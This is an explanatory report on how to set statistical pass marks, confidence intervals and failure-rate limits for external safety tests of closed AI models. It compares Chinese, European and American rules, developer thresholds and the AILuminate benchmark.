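# Pass/fail gates with confidence intervals for safety tests of closed AI models

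## What does it mean for a closed AI model to pass a safety test?

A safety test of an AI model consists of a set of inputs and a rule for judging the model's outputs. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers run these tests on their own models, and outsiders increasingly do too. At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of six large AI firms signed a document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

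An outsider who tests a closed model gets a score and has to use it to reach a decision. A gate is the rule that maps each possible result to pass, fail or inconclusive. The authority sets this rule before testing, with little settled practice to draw on. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

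### Testing from outside

A closed model is one whose developer keeps its weights (the numbers that training produced) private and lets others use it only through an app or a programming interface. Outside testers have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, internal activity or training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect the model's internals and train it further, and with "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and the developer's own findings. Black-box testers can still run test sets, write attacks by hand and use a program to search for prompts that make the model fail. If the developer has placed a filter in front of the model, they cannot test the two separately, so any rate they measure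 applies to the combination.

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too little for a rigorous audit, largely because testers cannot cover every possible input, so the findings depend on which prompts they thought to send. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should accept, and identifies one advantage that matters for statistical methods, which is that auditors can easily query the system many times. The same paper claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. As Casper and colleagues note, a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Each result shows only how the model answered one prompt, and auditors must infer how it would answer others.

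### The score and the failure rate

Testers usually use a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. AdvBench, a well-known public benchmark, has 520 prompts. In the simplest case, a trial consists of sending one prompt once and labeling the answer acceptable or unacceptable. If *k* of *n* trials produce unacceptable answers, the observed score is *k*/*n*.

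The authority cares about the failure rate, which is the share of all cases in a defined population on which the model behaves unacceptably. The test only estimates this rate. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the institute's publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, similarly distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance across the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the wider population are larger because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. When NIST compared 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions of one benchmark but not across the wider population.

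Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester elicits answers, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling method. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. For example, a stricter grader who counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate. A 1% limit that specifies none of these factors is therefore not yet a requirement that a model could meet or fail.

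In a hypothetical case, an authority wants to test a closed model, M. It has described in writing a large population of requests for dangerous help, the settings under which it will send them, and what counts as harmful help in an answer. M's true failure rate is the share of those requests on which it would give harmful help. To meet the requirement, that rate must be below a limit of 1%, so a rate of exactly 1% is too high. The authority also accepts at most a 5% risk of passing M if M does not meet the requirement.

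Suppose the tester draws 1,000 requests at random and M gives harmful help on 8 of them. The score is 0.8%, so a rule that passes any score under 1% would pass the model. A second tester who draws another 1,000 requests from the same population might well count 12 failures, or 1.2%, and fail it, without either tester making a mistake. If M's true failure rate is exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 gives 10 failures on average, and chance alone produces 8 or fewer about one time in three. The rule would pass such a model 46% of the time, far more than 5%.

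### Confidence intervals and upper bounds

The standard remedy is to report the uncertainty along with the score, as Miller (2024) urged for language-model evaluations in general in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Testers usually report it as a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample by a set procedure. In a 95% interval, the percentage describes the procedure. If a thousand testers each drew their own 1,000 requests, sent them to M and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of those intervals would contain M's true failure rate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who stressed that this long-run coverage applies to the sequence of intervals and not to any single one. The coverage also depends on the procedure's assumptions being true, including random sampling.

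Once a 95% interval has been calculated as, say, 0.3% to 1.6%, it either contains the true failure rate or does not. Greenland and colleagues therefore reject the usual reading, that there is a 95% chance the true rate lies between those two numbers. Assigning a probability to the true rate requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Intervals built with a prior are called credible intervals.

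The mistake is common among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% may be too low. But on different questions, medical residents and nursing faculty in the United States answered correctly only about 12% to 46% of the time. The review did not cover laypeople, but there is no obvious reason to expect officials without statistical training to do better.

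A gate with a limit on failures needs only the upper end of the interval, because a low failure rate is no reason to withhold a pass. The tester therefore computes a 95% upper bound, which is the top of a one-sided confidence interval. Over many repetitions of the test, this bound will be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. With 8 failures in 1,000 trials, a standard exact method gives an upper bound of about 1.4%, which is above the limit, so M does not pass. Other methods give somewhat different bounds, so the choice of method can decide a close case.

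### The test behind the gate

Comparing an upper bound with a limit amounts to a hypothesis test, and the important choice is what to presume. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying language models, starts from the hypothesis that the model's true failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, and certifies the model only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The test therefore presumes that M does not meet its limit, and M passes only if its results would be improbable for such a model.

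If the authority instead presumed M to be safe and looked for proof of danger, a short test would favour the developer, since a handful of trials seldom proves anything. According to Kaur, drug authorities once made a similar error when they took the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and thalidomide was among the failures that followed. Feng and colleagues presume that M is unsafe, so it does not pass when there is too little evidence. Even a hundred trials without a failure leave the upper bound on M's failure rate near 3%, which is not low enough to pass.

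All this pushes the pass mark below the limit. The cut-off is the largest number of observed failures that still passes. For the case of a grader who makes no errors, the formula in Feng and colleagues places the critical score at the limit minus 1.645 standard errors, where 1.645 is the multiplier that corresponds to a 5% risk. For M and 1,000 trials:

0.01 − 1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0048

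M must therefore score under 0.48%, or at most 4 failures. An exact calculation gives the same cut-off. The limit is still 1%, and a developer who complains that the authority has secretly halved it has confused the limit with the cut-off. The authority sets the limit according to how much harm it will tolerate. The cut-off depends on that limit, the accepted risk and the number of trials, and more trials would move it closer to 1%.

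If M fails 5 or more of the 1,000 trials, the tester has not shown that it meets the limit, but this does not necessarily show that M breaks it. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would produce 16 or more failures about as rarely as it would produce 4 or fewer. An authority can therefore reserve "fail" for 16 or more failures and call 5 to 15 inconclusive. The scores of 0.8% and 1.2%, which looked like opposite verdicts, would both be inconclusive.

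### False pass and false fail

Any such rule can produce a false pass, where a model passes although its true failure rate is at or above the limit, or a false fail, where a model does not pass although its true failure rate is below the limit. An inconclusive result for a model below the limit counts as a false fail. In this setting, statisticians call these type I and type II errors, and factory inspectors, who face the same problem with batches of parts, speak of the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. Exact calculation for 1,000 independent trials shows how the two rules trade one error against the other.

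| True failure rate | Chance of a pass if any score under 1% passes | Chance of a pass with a cut-off of 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 44% |
| 1.0% (at the limit) | 46% | 2.9% |
| 1.2% | 24% | 0.7% |

The second row shows the drawback of the stricter rule: a model twice as good as the limit requires still passes less than half the time. Its developer then faces delay and further testing, and the people who would have used the model have to wait. Feng and colleagues describe this as the unnecessary withholding of safe and useful models. The harm from a false pass falls on users and on third parties who had no say in the decision.

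In tests for dangerous capabilities, wrongly passing a model can do far more harm than wrongly failing one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do alone, argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so statistical practice should reverse its usual priorities. It also calls for any claim of safety to rest on evidence that the effect lies within bounds set in advance, not merely on a failure to find a significant difference. Whether 5% is strict enough depends on the harm in question and can't be decided by a statistical formula.

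The 5% limits how often the gate passes a model that should not pass, but more than 5% of the models that pass may still be bad. If 1,000 models come to the gate, 900 with a true failure rate of exactly 1% and 100 with a rate of 0.5%, the cut-off of 4 passes about 26 of the first group and 44 of the second. More than a third of the 70 passes are then false, although the gate has worked as designed. Greenland and colleagues likewise note that the error rate describes very many uses of a test, so an authority that has just passed M cannot tell from it how likely that pass is to be a mistake.

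### A ceiling on behaviour and a ceiling on capability

M's gate sets an upper limit on harmful behaviour. The tester asks for something the model should refuse, and the bad event is that the model helps. A second kind of gate sets an upper limit on dangerous capability, and the bad event is that the model succeeds at a task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example from computer security, a threshold at which a system can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. According to NPR, developers who find a high capability may add safeguards against misuse, while those who find undesirable behaviour may disclose it or postpone a release.

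In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi define the capability gate as a one-sided test of whether the true success rate is below a safety threshold, given *k* successes in *n* independent trials. M's gate is the same test with failures counted instead of successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't. By their calculation, several widely cited reports that a capability was absent used tests too weak to support the accompanying policy claims.

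The harder problem with a capability gate is what the trials measure. Nobody can test directly whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so evaluators use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the current practice of setting the pass condition some safety buffer below the dangerous level. M can also score low because it refuses requests. Refusal is the desired result at a behaviour gate, but at a capability gate it leaves open whether M could have done the task, and a tester with black-box access cannot retrain the model to find out.

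## Which pass marks do regulators and developers already use?

A written rule can serve as a gate like M's only if it has a limit, a sample size and some allowance for chance. China's national standard for generative AI sets a numerical limit and sample size but makes no allowance for chance. European and American law leaves the numbers to developers, who set different thresholds for different tests.

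### China's 90% mark

China's pass marks appear in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 after a preliminary draft in October 2023. Companies that file a generative AI service with the authorities should assess it against this document and submit a report. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard with the same pass marks, GB/T 45654-2025, whose full title begins *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025.

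Under the 2025 standard, the assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 of these at random, asks the model, and has people check the answers. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must qualify. The assessor also draws at least 1,000 questions for a check by technical means, such as keyword filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories), which also has a 90% pass mark. The 2024 document treated keywords and classifiers as separate checks, so a service had to reach 90% on three checks.

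A model that refused every question would do very well on that test, so the standard also requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and at most 5% of those from the second. M's gate has no limit on refusals, so a version of M that refused everything would pass it.

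The numbers differ in legal force. The 2025 standard requires the 90% mark in its main text but puts the sample sizes and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". A catalogue entry for *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists the whole standard as recommended. The 2024 document says that bank sizes "should" reach the stated minimum, and under its rules, failing to meet a "should" does not affect the overall conclusion. The 2024 document also lets the provider do the assessment itself, so one company may write the questions, grade the answers and report the result. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are.

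### What the missing interval costs

Neither document's test method mentions a confidence interval. Under the 2025 standard, a result is compliant if it reaches every mark and non-compliant otherwise, with no inconclusive band. A service therefore passes with 900 qualifying answers out of 1,000 and fails with 899.

If the 1,000 questions are independent draws from a large population, a model whose true rate of qualifying answers is 89% will still meet the 90% requirement about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate just below 90% will pass slightly more than half the time. To hold the risk of a false pass to 5%, as M's authority does, the assessor would have to require 916 qualifying answers instead of 900. The table gives the same calculation for the refusal tests.

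| Check | Minimum sample | Mark | Failures the mark allows | Failures allowed at a 5% risk of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 | at least 90% | 100 | 84 |
| Refusals of questions to be refused | 300 | at least 95% | 15 | 8 |
| Refusals of questions to be answered | 300 | at most 5% | 15 | 8 |

The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse will reach the 95% mark about 28% of the time.

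The 17% figure depends on what the 89% refers to. If it is the model's rate on a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, and each question always gets the same verdict, then a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank and its rate varies less by chance. The model then passes about 9% of the time. NIST's distinction between the questions in a benchmark and the wider population of questions matters here because the standard calls for refreshing the bank at least once a month, which suggests that the test is meant to cover more than one fixed list.

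Requiring two checks also makes the test stricter, probably by accident. If the manual and technical checks use separate random samples and neither mislabels an answer, a model at 89% passes both only about 3% of the time. However, a model at 91%, which meets the requirement, fails at least one about 23% of the time, and a model just under the mark still passes both more than a quarter of the time. The text does not require the two samples to differ. If the assessor runs both checks on the same answers, two perfect graders would agree, so the second check would not make the test stricter.

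It is reasonable to leave the interval out, because the rule is easy to apply and rarely passes a model that is far below the mark. A single check passes a model with a true rate of 88% less than 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% less than once in 100,000. An authority that picked 90% as a round number may not mind if chance decides the result within a two-point range near the mark. It would mind much more at a limit like M's. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is about a tenth of the limit when the limit is a 10% failure rate, but nearly a third when it is 1%. An authority that copied the Chinese procedure and changed only the percentage would therefore have a much weaker gate.

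Pooling the risks into one rate is a bigger problem than chance. The 31 risks include promotion of terrorism, incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination, breaches of business ethics and, for some specialised services, answers that are merely unhelpful. Every unacceptable answer counts the same. Only 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions need to cover terrorism and extremism, so a model that answered all 50 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would have a qualifying rate of 97.5% and pass comfortably. An interval around the pooled rate would not reveal this failure. M's authority avoids the problem by defining its population as only requests for dangerous help.

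### European law asks for evaluations without a number

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest testing duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in that class. These providers must evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and attack them to look for weaknesses. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate. According to NPR, it recommends but does not require that large developers use third-party evaluators.

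The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Signatories define their own risk tiers, largely by what a model can do, and explain how they decide, with a safety margin, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Their evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and outside evaluators should take part, with some exceptions. The chapter sets no numeric limit or confidence level for the verdict.

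A developer could therefore adopt M's gate under the Code, or a much looser one, and would have to justify either. The Act's reference to standardised protocols allows a future technical standard to set a sample size or an interval. Until one does, a European regulator can reject a developer's pass mark only by arguing that the reasoning behind it is poor, because there is no official number to compare it with.

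### American laws audit the developer's own rules

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template shared by all three, in which large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on how they apply it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, along with parts of the EU's AI Act, as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose what they find. Illinois also requires an audit by an independent third party.

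*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California still has to make. That detail matters for a statistical gate because anyone with the test results can check the verdict if the framework states a limit, a number of trials and a confidence level, but not if it only promises "rigorous testing".

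The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the most specific about auditors. It requires developers with frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets whatever materials are reasonably necessary, which is more than black-box access. However, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

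The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and set out the audit's methodology. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, but its audit provisions include no failure rate, sample size or confidence level for a model test. The framework must describe how the developer defines its own capability thresholds and how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model.

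Suppose M's developer writes in its framework that it will release a model only if fewer than 1% of sampled requests produce harmful help. It runs 1,000 trials, counts 8 failures and releases M. An auditor would find that the developer followed its rule, although the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.4%. If the framework had required the upper bound to be below 1%, the auditor would have had a deviation to report. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so one that publishes a strict gate is bound by it. A vague rule leaves an auditor fewer deviations to find. A developer may also change its framework later, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

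NPR's statement in autumn 2026 that no law requires third-party evaluations remains true despite the Illinois duty, if an evaluation means testing a model. An Illinois auditor could do the whole job from documents and interviews.

California has started to build a separate system of outside assessors, called independent verification organisations, under SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as a voluntary scheme. His office says these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methodologies and stay independent of the companies they assess, and that working groups will help to identify safety standards. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, defined an audit as a check against either state law or an "advanced safety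 standard", which could lead to a pass mark.

Whether an outside assessor needs a pass mark depends on its role. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) surveys American proposals that range from audits of particular uses to certification of models, government approval before release, and outside staff embedded in AI companies. An embedded evaluator can write a report and leave the verdict to others, but a body that certifies or approves models has to say yes or no, so it has a pass mark even if it doesn't write one down. The Center also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

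The federal government has left the pass mark even more open. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), fits on one page. Under its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company could satisfy that wording with controls intended to catch only half of all harmful answers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing methodology, and the signatories will meet regularly to work out standards.

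A separate federal framework may include pass marks, but outsiders cannot check. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary framework under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release. Three months later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates were still asking the White House to publish it. If the framework includes a pass mark, developers may know it.

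### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The law leaves developers this freedom, and they have written their own thresholds, some of them only in words. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its "High" and "Critical" capability levels by the kind of harm a model could make possible, so someone still has to decide which test scores correspond to each level.

Anthropic set numerical thresholds for many individual tests in its 2025 system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4, one capability gate for AI research was solving more than half of 42 hard software problems, averaged over ten runs.

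Averaging ten runs reduces the randomness in the model's answers to those 42 problems, but not the uncertainty from which problems the test happened to include. If a model solves 40% of the 42 problems, and they are a random sample of a wider class, the 95% upper bound for the whole class can still be above 50%. The test would then not have shown that the model's ability across the class is below the threshold, even though its score is.

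A developer might treat a threshold as crossed only when the score is significantly above it. The model then counts as safe unless the test shows otherwise, whereas under M's gate it counts as unsafe unless the test shows otherwise. Both rules use a 95% interval, so a regulator who reads only "95% interval" in a system card cannot tell which rule the developer applied.

Numeric thresholds also become less useful as models improve. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic said the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the tests could no longer rule out the level of concern. It relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. Outsiders cannot rerun that survey, though it may well have been the better evidence by then.

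Developers' reports often give too little detail for readers to reconstruct a verdict. NPR found that system cards can give scant detail about how results were reached. Several evaluation organisations have responded with AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Evaluators who follow it answer questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model, but received four and cut the scope of its assessment. A gate that specifies thousands of trials is of little use if the evaluator has only a few days to run and grade them.

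### AILuminate grades against a reference system

The industry consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark for chat systems, in December 2024. The benchmark sends each system about 12,000 hidden prompts across twelve categories of hazard and counts the responses that violate its written rules. The system then gets one of five grades, four of which depend on how it compares with a reference system that MLCommons assembled from smaller, freely available models.

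| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | more than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference system's rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference system's rate |

A relative grade helps a buyer compare a product with what is already available, and MLCommons can assign one without deciding how much harm is tolerable. A regulator has to make that decision, and the middle grades are hard for it to use. If the reference system violated the rules on 2% of prompts, a "Good" system could have a violation rate from 1% to 3%. M could earn that grade with a failure rate three times its limit. If MLCommons later adopted a safer reference system, M's grade could fall even though M hadn't changed.

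Only "Excellent" sets a fixed limit, and it is ten times stricter than M's. None of the five definitions includes a confidence interval. On 12,000 prompts, a system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% produces 12 violations on average. About 46% of the time, it would produce 11 or fewer, enough for the top grade on the raw score. Limiting that risk to 5% would mean allowing at most 6 violations. The middle grades are also uncertain because the reference system's rate is itself an estimate from a finite test.

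## How should the limit be set?

M's limit depends on how much harm the authority will tolerate, so no test result can show that 1% is right. Two authorities could agree on every calculation from the same results and still disagree about M because one tolerates less harm.

Older industries have also had to choose such numbers. Aviation allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure that *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) attributes to decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites British nuclear figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year. Each of these numbers is stated per unit of exposure, such as an hour of flight. The unit for M is one request from the defined population.

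AI developers have mostly avoided stating such a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept, and observes that companies have instead defined their thresholds by what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they express their risk tolerance in numbers. One provider scored 0% on this because its framework referred only to "severe harm" without defining it. It would have earned some credit for describing a scenario and giving its probability.

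### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

An authority can derive a limit from the number of harmful answers it is willing to tolerate in a year:

limit = tolerated harmful answers ÷ (requests × share of requests that are risky)

Suppose M receives 1 billion requests a year and 0.01% of them, or 100,000, are for dangerous help. If the authority tolerates 1,000 harmful answers a year, the limit is 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1%.

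The figure of 1,000 needs a justification too. The authority might accept one serious injury a year and estimate that one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to such an injury. Accepting one injury is a value judgement, while the other inputs are estimates that could be wrong. The table shows how changing one input affects the limit.

| Change | Risky requests a year | Tolerated harmful answers | Limit |
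|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Risky share is 0.05% | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Risky share is 0.002% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| M's traffic doubles | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| One harmful answer in 100 leads to an injury | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

The risky share is hard to measure because risky requests are rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and that a system which catches a useful fraction of rare cases will also raise false alarms.

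Suppose M's developer has a classifier that catches 90% of the risky requests but flags 0.02% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 0.029% of all traffic, nearly three times the true share of risky requests. If the authority used this figure, it would set the limit at about 0.34% instead of 1%. A classifier that missed most risky requests would make the limit too lenient. Testers with black-box access cannot see M's traffic, so the authority depends on the developer for these figures, and the developer gains from reporting a low share.

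The errors also multiply. If the traffic, the risky share and the injury rate could each be three times higher or lower than estimated, the limit could be anywhere from 0.04% to 27%. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, but a comparable range is still about 0.15% to 6.7%. The authority can choose a cautious value for each input and publish the calculation so that others can redo it when better figures arrive. It can also tie the limit to M's traffic, because a model with a 1% failure rate gives twice as many harmful answers when it receives twice as many risky requests.

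A limit based on traffic applies only to a test whose requests resemble that traffic. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. But it had chosen conversations likely to produce bad answers, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. A regulator would therefore learn very little from comparing the remaining 9% with a traffic-based limit.

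### Limits relative to another model or tool

An authority that cannot agree on a tolerable amount of harm might instead require M to be about as safe as something already in use. AILuminate defines its middle grades this way, by comparison with a reference system. Drug regulators have a more developed version, the non-inferiority trial, in which a new treatment must not be worse than an existing one by more than a set margin.

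The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) covers evidence that a drug works. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers safety, which is closer to M's case. Under the draft, a safety comparison must show that the new treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The sponsor fixes the margin before the trial, and the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie on the acceptable side of it. EMA wants a clinical reason for a safety margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk, so someone still has to decide how much extra harm is tolerable.

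Suppose a reference model gives harmful help on 0.8% of risky requests, and the authority allows M to be at most 0.2 percentage points worse. This relative limit is harder to meet than an absolute limit of 1% because the reference model's rate is also uncertain. If testers send 10,000 separately drawn requests to each model and count 80 failures for each, the 95% upper bound on M's own failure rate is about 0.96%, so M passes the absolute limit. The upper bound on the difference between the models is about 0.21 points, so M fails the relative limit. Sending the same requests to both models could narrow the confidence interval for the difference.

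Another way to set a margin is to preserve part of a known benefit. In EMA's example, earlier trials show that an existing drug beats a placebo by 10 to 16 points. A margin of 4 would preserve at least 6 of the 10 points, or 60%. EMA cautions that this fraction is not a clinical justification, since a large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable. Likewise, if safeguards cut a reference model's harmful answers from 60% to 1%, a rule that preserved 60% of the reduction would allow M a failure rate of almost 25%.

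A relative test can also pass a bad model if the test's requests are too easy to refuse. EMA calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity, and warns that a trial without it makes treatments look more alike than they are. If the requests are so blunt that both models refuse nearly all of them, M will appear as safe as the reference even if it is far easier to manipulate with subtler requests. A tester can guard against this by including a model known to be unsafe and checking that the test detects it.

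The choice of reference also matters. Ziosi and colleagues list inconsistent baselines as an unresolved problem in judging the extra risk a model adds. M may add little to what people can already do with a leading chatbot but a lot to what they can do with a search engine. The standard can also drift if each approved model becomes the reference for the next. Five successive models, each 0.2 points worse than the last, would raise the failure rate by a full point even though each met the margin. An authority can prevent this by keeping one fixed reference, if it can still run the same version years later.

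### Stricter limits for worse harms

A single limit treats every harmful answer alike. An authority can instead set tiers, for example 0.01% for help with weapons that could kill many people, 0.1% for help with violence against one person and 2% for help with petty fraud. If requests of each type are equally common, these limits imply that the authority regards an answer in the strictest tier as 200 times worse than one in the most lenient, a judgement that others can challenge once the tiers are written down.

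Engineers already set different limits for different parts of a larger system. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, suggest that a network for reading traffic signs might need a high score on stop signs but could have a lower one on parking signs. They also found large differences between categories within one image classifier, which an average over all the images would have hidden. When they altered images slightly at random, the estimated chance of a confident mistake was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

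Tiers prevent a developer from offsetting dangerous answers in one area with good behaviour in another, which the pooled rate in China's standard allows. Tiers also require more testing, since each needs its own sample. A model would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to pass the strictest tier above at a 5% risk.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl propose a procedure that separates the choice of limit from the test. They argue that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. This fairly describes European and American law but overlooks China's 90% mark.

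In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal, an authority publicly sets the acceptable failure probability, δ (delta), and the input domain, ε (epsilon). The input domain covers the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. They want regulators and developers to define ε together, because it depends on the conditions in which people will use the system.

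In the second stage, the developer runs two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to compute an upper bound on the failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ. Anyone who repeats the test with the same δ and ε can confirm or challenge the result.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They set δ at one in a billion per operating hour and divide it among different causes of failure, which they call risk budgeting:

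total risk ≈ sum of (exposure weight × failure probability under that condition) ≤ δ

The exposure weight is how often the system meets the condition. Glare is brief, and lens scratches are less common but more likely to cause a failure. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1. The regulator can give each condition its own budget, and a developer whose system fails can see which condition needs more work. However, the sum could miss combinations such as low sun on a scratched lens, where the network may fail more often than under either condition alone.

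The formula also weights failures by how common they are, regardless of severity. A system could therefore stay within its budget while failing often in a rare but grave situation, unless the regulator added severity tiers.

Levy and Perl use the braking example to describe how certification would work, but they don't report certifying a real system. They give no number of images, measured failure rate or verdict. They call the example a proof of concept and say full validation would require a real deployed system.

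### How RoMA and gRoMA compute the bound

Levy and Katz designed RoMA for networks that sort images into categories. It measures how often small random changes to one image would cause a confident mistake:

1. The tester makes many copies of the image, typically 1,000, and alters each one at random within a set size.
2. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every category, and the tester records the highest score among the wrong categories.
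3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, the tester rescales them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and checks again. If they still do not fit, RoMA gives no result.
4. The tester works out how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the score that counts as a confident mistake. The normal curve then gives the probability of crossing that line.

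In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and a score above 0.6 counted as a confident mistake. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the chance of a confident mistake is about 4%.

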